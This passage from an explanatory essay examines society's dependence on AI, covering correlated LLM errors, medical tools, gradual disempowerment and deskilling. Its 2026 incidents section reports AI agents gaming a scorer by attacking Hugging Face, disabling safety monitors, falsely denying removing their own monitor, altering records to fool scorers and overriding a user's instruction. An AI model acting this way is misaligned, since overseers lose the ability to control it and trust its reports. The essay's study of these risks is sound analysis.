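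The result also depends on competition, because two firms can't hire the same person. Two hospitals that use the same sepsis alarm don't compete in this way, since a correct diagnosis at one takes nothing away from the other. In medicine, the main danger of sharing a tool is that a second opinion is no longer independent of the first.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Someone who distrusts one LLM can ask another company's, but this helps only if the second model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and compared the answers of each pair on the questions both got wrong.

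| Set of answers | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that trend continues, AI systems will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a second system will catch a smaller share of them.

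Random guessing is a low standard for comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who studied from the same textbook would also give many of the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. They tested models available by early 2025 on questions with fixed answers, so their percentages may not apply to current models or to open-ended medical advice.

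The team also simulated a job market with real CVs. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same LLM for the same job, all would pick the same quarter, and 75% would get none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were unfair.

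Other results from the simulation are more favourable to sharing. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models from different companies. These models had more errors in common than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. When all firms used the same LLM, applicants who did get a job were also more likely to get one they preferred, because several firms wanted them and they could choose.

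Shared errors are a particular problem when one AI system checks another. Experts interviewed by KFF Health News suggested that hospitals could monitor their AI tools this way, with a person overseeing both systems, but acknowledged that this would add to hospitals' costs. Kim and colleagues had LLMs grade other LLMs' answers. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. A hospital that uses an LLM as a checker would need to compare some of the LLM's verdicts with answers that people have established independently.

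### What a second reader is worth

Suppose 100,000 patients have a disease and the first reader, human or machine, misses 5% of them, or 5,000 people. If a second reader then checks every case, the number still missed depends on how often the two readers make the same mistakes.

| Second reader | Share of first reader's misses repeated | Patients missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Makes independent errors, also misses 5% | 5% | 250 |
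| Makes many of the same errors | 60% | 3,000 |
| Same model again, repeating every error | 100% | 5,000 |

All three second readers could have the same 5% miss rate when tested alone, so a hospital can't use their accuracy to choose between them. It has to test them on the cases that the first reader missed.

The 60% in the table is an assumption about how often the second reader errs when the first has erred. Kim and colleagues' 60% is a different measure, of how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both are wrong. The small NHS experiment on breast screening gives a rough estimate of the table's rate for medical images. Readers in that experiment overlooked 29% of the software's misses without AI and 61% with it. At those rates, a second reader would miss about 1,450 of the 5,000 patients when working without the AI's marks and 3,050 when working with them. Automation bias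 can therefore turn a fairly independent human reader into one who mostly repeats the machine's errors.

The 29% is also evidence that people's errors aren't fully independent of a machine's, since a faint tumour is hard for both to detect. 250 is a best case that real pairs of readers are unlikely to reach.

Asking the same model a question twice can help, because if the answers differ, the user knows that at least one is unreliable. Scientific American describes a tool for genetic counsellors that gave different results when its testers repeated a question. But matching answers provide little reassurance, because the model may have made the same mistake twice.

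### Can one correction fix every hospital?

The maker of a shared AI system can correct an error everywhere at once, which is a great advantage over scattered human judgement. If 10,000 doctors each tend to overlook the same early sign of sepsis, somebody has to find and retrain them one by one, and some will forget. When the error is in an AI they all use, its maker can send them all the same update. A shared error could therefore do less harm in total, even though it affects more people while it lasts.

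Epic's sepsis model is a useful test of this argument. The Michigan study reported the model's problem in 2021, three years after the model came out, and an improved version followed in 2022. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. The correction was slow and incomplete, though no retraining programme for doctors could easily have reached as many hospitals.

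The argument is stronger for a chatbot that runs on its supplier's computers, because the supplier can change every user's answers overnight. But an update can introduce a new error just as quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 crashed computers, so everyone knew something was wrong. If an update made a chatbot slightly worse at judging drug doses, the chatbot would still appear to work normally. Suppliers can limit this danger by giving an update to a few users first and comparing their results with everyone else's, provided that someone checks those results against patients' outcomes.

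Local training, which Epic added in the second version, makes it less likely that every hospital has the same fault. But it also makes faults harder to correct centrally, because each hospital has its own variant to test. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set its alert threshold at 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would miss many more cases, while the software would appear to be working normally.

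## What if the systems that society depends on are misaligned?

A misaligned system's mistakes tend to serve a goal that its users don't share. A sepsis alarm with the wrong threshold may miss patients or go off too often, depending on the setting, but neither mistake serves a goal. One form of misaligned behaviour is what Grey and Segerie call *specification gaming*, in which a system follows its instructions literally but in a way that defeats their purpose.

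If faulty planning software keeps some hospital patients too long and sends others home too early, both groups will complain. But if every mistake serves the same goal, and managers judge the software by how well it meets that goal, the mistakes can look like an improvement.

### A hospital with excellent figures

Suppose a hospital trains an AI system to schedule admissions and rewards it for short stays, because managers want patients to recover sooner. The numbers in this example are invented. Doctors refer 1,000 people to the hospital each month, of whom 900 are routine patients who stay 4 days and 100 are complicated patients who stay 14. The system learns that half of the complicated patients go to another hospital if it offers them a late date. The death rate is 1% for routine patients. For complicated patients, it is 10% if they are treated promptly and 16% if they wait and go elsewhere.

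| | Before the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted | 1,000 | 950 |
| Average stay | 5.0 days | 4.5 days |
| Deaths in this hospital | 19 (1.9%) | 14 (1.5%) |
| Deaths among all 1,000 people, wherever treated | 19 | 22 |

The hospital's average stay and death rate both fall because people who need long stays have gone elsewhere. No patient goes home any earlier, and three more people die each month overall. But a manager who sees only the hospital's own figures has good reason to give the system more authority.

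This can happen without the system intending it, if it learns that certain appointment offers lead to higher rewards. People game targets too, but a clerk who put off the sickest patients would know what she was doing, and a colleague might object. The hospital could discover the problem by tracking every patient doctors refer to it, including those it never treats.

### Why a test might not reveal it

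Before buying the system, the hospital might test it on last year's records. The complicated patients in those records have already been in hospital, so the system cannot put them off, and it passes the test.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses this *evaluation gap* between tests and real use. A test covers particular tasks under particular conditions, and may leave out the users, permissions and incentives that shape what a system does later. The paper also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. A trial can show that the scheduling system is able to shorten stays, but may not show how it will do so.

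A more capable system might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Grey and Segerie use the term *treacherous turn* for a system that appears aligned in training and reveals other priorities once it is in use and capable enough. Regular audits of such a system would measure only how it behaves during audits. A gap in testing is a reason for uncertainty, but Sienicki and Sienicki stress that it doesn't prove a hidden danger exists.

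### How dependence weakens the power to stop AI

If the hospital does find out, it can switch the system off. But it no longer employs the people who used to plan admissions, and the first day without a schedule would be chaotic.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that an off switch is often a practical and effective safeguard. It works if people can spot the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without causing a greater hazard. Dependence makes it harder to stop them safely. Once an essential service runs on AI, operators have a strong reason to keep it running, because stopping it does immediate and visible harm, while the harm from continuing may be uncertain and months away. They still have the legal authority and physical access to stop it, but they become less able to use them as the people who could take over leave or forget how to do the work.

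The University of Michigan's hospital could easily switch off its sepsis alarm during the pandemic because its doctors and nurses were still looking for sepsis themselves. If they had left that task entirely to the alarm, the hospital would have had to keep using a bad alarm or go without one.

Laws can give people authority to stop AI without making it practical to do so. In July 2026, US lawmakers proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026). Such a law would not supply the staff a hospital would need to run without AI, so officials might hesitate to use that authority, much as a developer might hesitate over a safety pause.

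Sienicki and Sienicki say this outcome is not inevitable. An independent fallback, staff who keep their expertise and a rehearsed procedure for switching over all make stopping a system less disruptive. They add that spare copies can keep a service going during a shutdown, but extra copies of a dangerous process make it harder to stop. A second licence for the same scheduling system would therefore not protect against misalignment.

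The paper analyses how such failures could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Its most doubtful claim is that operators would keep a dangerous system running. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, despite the great cost to airlines. But two crashes are hard to ignore, and most airlines could fly other aircraft. If a scheduling system put off the sickest patients, the harm might be easy to miss, and hospitals might have no alternative system to use.

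### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar argument to society as a whole. In their account, people lose influence because the economy, culture and the state no longer depend on them. This can happen even if no AI system seizes power and each system does what its owner asks.

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Companies therefore have to produce things that ordinary people want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives people some leverage even over rulers who hold no elections. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which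 depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

But people also have votes and property, which don't depend on their being useful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, suggests that wealth, formal power and aligned AI could together keep decisions in people's interests. Most pensioners do no paid work, for example, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

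Kulveit and colleagues would reply that rights rest partly on need. They argue that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, and that officials and soldiers who can refuse orders help protect those rights. Pensioners also benefit from living among people whose work the state still needs. The premise is therefore plausible if it is limited to the claim that rights depend partly on need. Nobody knows how well votes and property would protect people if the need for them disappeared, because that has never happened.

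### If AI does the work

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could compete with people at nearly every mental task, including the new ones they would otherwise move to. Wages would then disappear. Governments would collect most of their taxes from AI profits, and automated policing would leave fewer people who could refuse an order.

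The obvious objection is that people own the AI. In an interview with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, Wiblin suggested that the profits would go to human beings, who would be richer than ever. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops this argument in more detail. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to what the systems cost to run, and governments could tax anything above that cost at more than 50%. The owners could also have AI invest for them, so they wouldn't need to understand the markets.

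Duvenaud thinks setting up protections of this kind is a great idea. But the paper argues that sharing the profits through the state only shifts the problem. People who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. The government would then have economic leverage over them, whereas until now they have had some over it.

Even if the objection is right, only a small fraction of people would own enough capital to live on, and economic power would be strongly concentrated. The objection is a good reason to doubt that AI would leave all of humanity without economic influence, but it offers little reassurance to people whose only asset is their work.

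### Competition and the people who could restrain it

Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to be at a competitive disadvantage if they keep people in jobs that AI could do. A firm whose employees review every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI decide. Employers also need years to train an expert but can copy a program quickly, and they pay social contributions only for people. Governments face similar pressure from rival states.

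Merely expecting AI can have the same effect. If hospitals expect software to read most scans in ten years, they may train fewer radiologists now. The resulting shortage would make the software necessary, even if it turned out worse than they had hoped.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that competition would be so hard to restrain. It argues that because a few countries and companies lead in AI, perhaps only a few dozen people would have to agree. They deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and governments can regulate companies. Aligned AI advisers would also truthfully warn these leaders if they were heading for disaster.

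Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people would notice, argue, organise and resist, as they have with earlier technologies.

Events in 2026 give Jedlička some support. Lawmakers proposed the kill switch and compulsory security audits within days of OpenAI disclosing that its agents had escaped a test. But resistance can fail. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that President Trump, on the advice of leading AI executives, has urged the industry to police itself. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of influence, and compare it to how the tobacco industry used its wealth over several decades to shape the law and public attitudes.

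Truthful advisers may not help much either, since leaders have often ignored good advice or appointed people who told them what they wanted to hear. If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but he doesn't claim that opposition would make the future safe. He thinks the worst disruption might come from conflict over AI before the most advanced systems arrive.

### Decline without a takeover

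Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose influence permanently because economic and political losses reinforce each other. People with less money have less political influence, and a government that needs them less has less reason to protect their income. The researchers distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be richer than today but have little say, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

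In the milder version, the economy would be growing and public services might work better than ever. The danger would be hard to see because, as in the invented hospital, the figures people watched would be improving.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power this way, but finds it hard to see how everyone could unless AI is misaligned, because the owners of AI and the heads of government would otherwise remain in charge. In what it describes as very rough notes, it guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The disagreement matters less to most people than it may seem, because a patient or benefit claimant would have little influence whether all humans lost power or only most did.

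Another objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with powerful AI to help. That is a fair point about losses that people notice. But a late response would need people who still had influence and knew how to run things, and if the argument is right, there would be fewer of them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to measure the decline in human influence early, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

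The other objection is that handing decisions to AI might be good. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI could serve their interests better than they do. If so, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. This objection is persuasive if people can establish that a system is aligned before they depend on it, and if they don't mind losing control as long as the results are good. The incidents of 2026 suggest that even the leading developers can't yet verify alignment reliably.

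### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so they could get a passing mark anyway. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

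This resembles the hospital example because the developers wanted agents to solve problems, but the agents pursued the score. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

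Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models accessed real computer systems without authorisation. These three companies blamed test environments accidentally left connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions. The people who set up the tests were therefore partly at fault, but the models still acted against real organisations once they could reach them. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected them.

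A British government evaluation also found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

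In October, OpenAI reported two cases from its own everyday programming work. On 3 October, an agent with instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat also switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation", according to The Korea Times. The agents may have followed their instructions too zealously, or they may tend to evade monitoring. Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI-Agent schaltet eigene Überwachung ab* notes that a false statement does not by itself prove intent to deceive.

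OpenAI disclosed another case on 18 November. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent wrote, but never ran, programs that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this was a side effect of a safety measure that trained models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

A United Nations scientific panel defines *loss of control* as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Stopping such a system can take time even when nobody depends on it. In a September incident at OpenAI, monitoring software raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and an employee began to investigate three minutes later. Berliner Zeitung reports that the agent nevertheless kept running for about two and a half hours after its unauthorised access.

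In February, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete but to wait for her approval. It started deleting them, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she had to run to her computer. The agent had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. It appears to have lost the instruction while condensing her larger inbox, so this may have been a malfunction rather than misalignment, though the difference hardly matters to the person trying to stop it.

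### What this means for hospitals and laboratories

The incidents show that capable agents built on models from several developers sometimes cross limits to complete a task, and that they may disable the monitoring itself. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot.

These incidents are much less relevant to the AI that most hospitals use today. Software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram can't send messages or change its own monitoring, so even if its makers trained it towards a poor target, it has few ways to pursue it. The incidents are more relevant to agents that can edit patients' records, order tests or renew prescriptions. For example, a hospital agent told not to disturb the night staff might silence an alarm, much as the agent at OpenAI silenced the security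 alerts.

A hospital also can't use these incidents to estimate how often this would happen. METR's 44 cases come without a count of the times agents behaved properly. SmarterArticles describes an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. That figure depends on the situations the researchers chose, and an agent that does routine work within tight permissions might overstep far less often. But even a low rate may not be safe. If a hospital's agents carried out 5,000 tasks a day and overstepped in one out of 1,000, staff would still have five incidents to find each day.

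AI agents sometimes fake results, which matters for laboratories that rely on them. Suppose a biologist has an agent analyse her data, and its training has favoured clear findings. The agent might drop inconvenient measurements and describe the analysis as complete. If she can't do the statistics herself, she would have no easy way to notice. A laboratory that keeps its raw data and has someone else repeat part of the analysis would be much more likely to catch the omission.

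None of these incidents is known to have harmed a patient. They also don't establish that AI systems seek power for its own sake, since most of the agents seem to have been trying to finish an assigned task. This is only partly reassuring, because the scheduling system in the invented example was also doing its assigned task.

### When AI checks AI

AI companies increasingly use AI to do their research, including research on whether AI is safe. A hospital that distrusts its scheduling system can count patient deaths without relying on that system. But when a company uses its own model to test whether its models are aligned, the model doing the testing may be misaligned in the same way, which could make the results unreliable.

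Misalignment could make the problem of shared errors worse, because a model that checks another model's work might share its goal as well as its blind spots. Suppose a company trains all its models to write reports that reviewers rate highly. A model doing safety research learns to make weak results look convincing, and a model checking the research learns to rate convincing reports highly. The company would conclude that its safety research was going well, even if neither model deliberately deceived anyone.

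The Hugging Face attack gives some reason to worry about automated checkers. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, when agents discussed altering the records of their own actions, the aim was always to trick the automated scorer rather than a person. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained successful alterations, all of them small. Agents also tended to help their "peers", which would be an unwelcome trait in a checker.

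The investigators themselves needed AI to get through the huge amount of material. In posts archived by The Code, they say they had no strong reason to believe that the AI systems helping them would sabotage the investigation. That judgement was probably reasonable, but they would have thought the same if the systems had sabotaged it skilfully. They expect this kind of oversight to get harder.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful. It describes a scenario in which millions of AI systems work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If they are aligned well enough to make some progress, each generation could help make the next one better aligned. If they aren't, they will make little progress, and people would probably notice unless the systems were deliberately hiding it. On this view, AI is unlikely to stay slightly misaligned for long. But this depends on the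 first generation being aligned well enough, and on people being able to tell whether reported progress is real.

A company can test a checker by planting known faults in another model and seeing whether the checker reports them. This reveals carelessness and many blind spots, but it works less well if the checker recognises planted faults or misses a kind of fault that nobody has thought to plant. Using another developer's model as the checker would reduce the chance of a shared flaw but not eliminate it, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A familiar older model might not share a flaw that arose in the latest training, but it might also fail to understand what the newer model is doing.

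People therefore still have to check some of the work themselves, and they need enough access to do it properly. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

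## Can dependence be reversed, and what keeps people able to act without AI?

People can check an AI system's work, or take it over, only if some of them still know how to do the work themselves. An institution that has lost this ability may have to rebuild several things, some of which take much longer than others.

Rusty skills probably return fastest. The accountants in Finland had clearly improved within about two years of losing their software. It is a bigger problem if people were never trained, since medical school and specialist training together usually take more than ten years. If a country stops training radiologists because software reads its scans, it can only replace them quickly by recruiting from countries that kept training them.

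Hospitals also stop updating paper forms and keeping a rota of second readers once software has made them unnecessary. A contract may commit the hospital to several more years of payments, and its records may be in a format that only the supplier's software can read. Even a hospital that overcomes these obstacles must compete with rivals that kept the tool. If software lets one radiologist do the work of two, a hospital that gives it up needs twice as many radiologists to earn the same income.

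Some doctors doubt that hospitals will need the old skills back. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio. He once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says they don't need to. His example shows that a backup skill can become unnecessary once doctors can use the new method to treat its own complications, but they can't use a chatbot to deal with its own outage.

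### What an AI system leaves behind

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the term *capability debris* for the loss of judgement and expertise that remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system. He distinguishes it from *procedural debris*, the routines that still depend on the system's output. If a hospital withdrew its sepsis alarm, for example, its night rota might still schedule checks only for patients with high scores. The nurses may be able to recognise sepsis but have no scheduled rounds on which they would see it. They would need a new rota, whereas nurses who had forgotten the signs would need retraining.

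A third kind, *data debris*, consists of the old system's classifications still in the records. If the hospital trains its next model on them, that model may learn the old one's mistakes.

Frimpong's test for capability debris is to ask, "Could staff perform the pre-AI task competently today, without the system?" Managers can ask this while the system is still running, when they have time to act on the answer.

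Frimpong's paper is conceptual and offers little evidence of how common such debris is. One of its two cases is a recruitment tool that Amazon dropped after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has documented how the tool affected recruiters' judgement afterwards. His other case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is well documented, but it shows unrepaired harm and lost trust rather than lost skill. The accounting firm he also cites is still the better evidence of lost skill.

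Frimpong proposes a procedure for withdrawing AI systems. An organisation would preserve the system's decisions, compare its working methods with those it used before adopting the system, test whether staff can still judge cases, and name someone responsible for the remaining problems. Because organisations would have to record evidence against themselves, he expects the procedure to work only if regulators or large customers insist on it and the law gives some protection to people who report failures honestly.

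### A model of skill loss

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use two equations to explore when people would lose a skill for good. *H* is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full skill). *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale as *H*. The first equation gives the change in human capability at each step:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

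The first part is learning, which is faster when people do more of the tasks themselves (1 − *D*), already know something (*H*) and still have something left to learn (1 − *H*). The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning again. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The parameters α and β set the speed of learning and forgetting.

With the paper's standard values (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03), someone with a skill of 0.8 gains about 0.005 in skill per step if she delegates a tenth of the tasks, but loses about 0.008 if she delegates half.

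The second equation gives the change in delegation:

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

People delegate more when the AI's advantage over them (*K* − *H*) is larger and when average delegation (*D̄*) is higher. The two equations can therefore create a feedback loop in which delegation weakens skill, and the wider gap between person and machine encourages more delegation.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, repeated this 50 times for each value of *K*, and recorded where human capability settled.

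| AI capability (*K*) | Long-run human capability |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

People's capability falls most steeply when AI capability (*K*) is about 0.85, which the researchers call the critical threshold. The "paradox" is that a slightly better AI system can leave people much less capable. The researchers also estimate *K* for real models by dividing the models' scores on four professional tests by human experts' scores. On this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and later models reached 0.94 or more, so AI would have crossed the threshold over three years ago. They caution that such tests may overstate what a model can do in real work.

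The threshold depends on where people start as well as on the AI. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. When *K* is 0.9, the AI is better than they are, so they delegate more and their skill collapses. But under the printed equations, someone who starts with a skill of 0.95 and delegates only 2% of her tasks to the same AI will delegate less and less and keep her skill. The model is therefore better for showing how a collapse could happen than for predicting when one will.

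### Switching AI off a quarter of the time

Park and colleagues then made the AI unavailable at random, with *K* fixed at 0.9.

| Share of time without AI | Long-run human capability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.127 |
| 5% | 0.16 |
| 12% | 0.208 |
| 20% | 0.278 |
| 25% | 0.346 |

In one paper's simulation, human capability is 2.7 times as high when AI is unavailable a quarter of the time as when it never fails. The figure is 2.3 times in the version that simulates individual people, which is described in the paper's supplement.

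The result depends on several assumptions. In the model, only practice maintains skill, every interruption forces people to practise, and people always delegate more to a better system, however much they value their own skill. The AI can do 70% of tasks. At each step, new people replace 2% of the population and start with only the current average capability, as if schools could teach no more than the average worker still knows. Park and colleagues report similar but slower losses when newcomers always start with a capability of 0.5.

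Even in the model, if the AI does all the work whenever it is available, interruptions lower average performance from 0.90 to about 0.76 (three quarters at 0.90 and one quarter at 0.346). People would also still have only a third of full skill. A society that accepted these interruptions would give up a lot of performance to be somewhat less helpless if the AI disappeared.

The paper claims that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. According to its supplement, a person with no skill would need about 2,000 steps without the AI to reach half of full skill. But the printed equation gives only about 92 steps, and another part of the paper gives a recovery time of 78. Full delegation halves a person's skill in 23 steps, so relearning is slower than forgetting but far from impossible. In the model, people stay dependent mainly because the better tool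 is still available, so they keep delegating.

The paper's link to real data is also weak. Park and colleagues base the forgetting rate for doctors on the Polish colonoscopy study, assuming that AI caused the whole fall in that study. For pilots, they treat a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill. Their model closely fits school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but the technology in that comparison was internet access, and they don't claim it caused the scores to fall. They reasonably describe the threshold as a "model-derived hypothesis".

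### Hand-flying and what pilots forget

The main remedies address different problems. No clinical trial has shown that any of them prevents deskilling, according to VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Lost skill | Simulator tests of pilots |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Lost skill, automation bias | Trials of decisions, not of later skill |
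| Giving a reason for agreeing | Automation bias | No clinical trial |
| Withholding AI's answers in training | Never-skilling | A trial in schools |
| Downtime drills | Outages | No comparison of hospitals with and without drills |
| A second supplier | Outages, disputes with suppliers | Calculations only |
| Tests of unassisted performance | Unnoticed skill loss | Practice in aviation, no trial in medicine |

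Airlines have more experience than hospitals with the first of these. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that continuous use of autopilots could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble. AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* reports that the agency had analyzed flight data, found an increase in manual handling errors, and encouraged pilots to fly by hand when their workload was low. Werfelman (2017) describes a second alert, which asked airlines to encourage manual flying in training and on ordinary flights, with crews judging when it was safe.

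Both alerts are recommendations, and the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) states that some other action may work as well. The agency later drew up a questionnaire, the *SAFO Survey for Training*, to ask 324 respondents what operators had done about the second alert. The practice may not have changed much. ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from the United Nations aviation body, cites data from three large airlines whose pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. It also credits new cockpit technology with reducing fatal accidents, so dependence on automation has coincided with safer flying.

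Studies of pilots suggest that some skills fade faster than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. Their thinking skills had suffered more. With the navigation systems off, many struggled to keep track of where they were and to work out what had gone wrong. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to practise reasoning and troubleshooting to keep those skills.

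*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reports less reassuring results on manual control. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Casner's team tested sixteen pilots, which may have been too few to detect a moderate decline. Neither study assigned pilots to practise more or less, so neither can show how much hand-flying is enough.

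If doctors lose skills the way pilots do, a physician who delegates diagnosis to AI will lose the ability to reason through a case sooner than an endoscopist will lose the ability to steer the camera. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that hospitals should concentrate practice on reasoning.

Working without AI can also harm patients. At the US Veterans hospitals, doctors found adenomas in about one more patient in twenty when they had detection software. If a clinic with that benefit did a tenth of its examinations without the software, its doctors would miss adenomas in about five more patients per 1,000. Doctors could instead practise on stored images with known answers, which takes time but harms nobody. In Park and colleagues' simulation, doing one task in five without AI raised long-run capability only from 0.16 to 0.31, which suggests that doctors would probably need a lot of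 practice.

### Deciding first and explaining agreement

Doctors who form a judgement before they see the AI's answer practise on every case, and every patient still benefits from the AI. Arthur Lazarus, a psychiatrist at Temple University, gives this advice in the Association of American Medical Colleges article *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*: "Do the work first, consult AI second." The software can enforce this by hiding its output until the doctor has recorded an answer.

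Answering before seeing the AI's answer may make doctors' decisions slightly worse, as it did for the final diagnosis and next steps in the trial by Everett and colleagues. A hospital might accept this small loss to preserve its doctors' skills, but no study has shown that answering first would preserve them. A doctor who knows the AI's answer is coming may also put less effort into her own.

There is better evidence that slowing people down reduces overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, and others had to wait or ask for it. Together, these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most,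 so busy doctors might look for ways around them.

Another approach is to make users give a reason for accepting the AI's answer. Many systems require a reason only when someone rejects it, which makes agreement the easier choice. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove that bias, but it takes time. A nurse who approves 200 recommendations a day and spends 30 seconds explaining each would spend an hour and 40 minutes on explanations. She would soon start pasting in the same sentence. A hospital could instead require reasons only in dangerous cases and in a random sample of the rest, and have a colleague read some of the explanations.

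### Training without the answers

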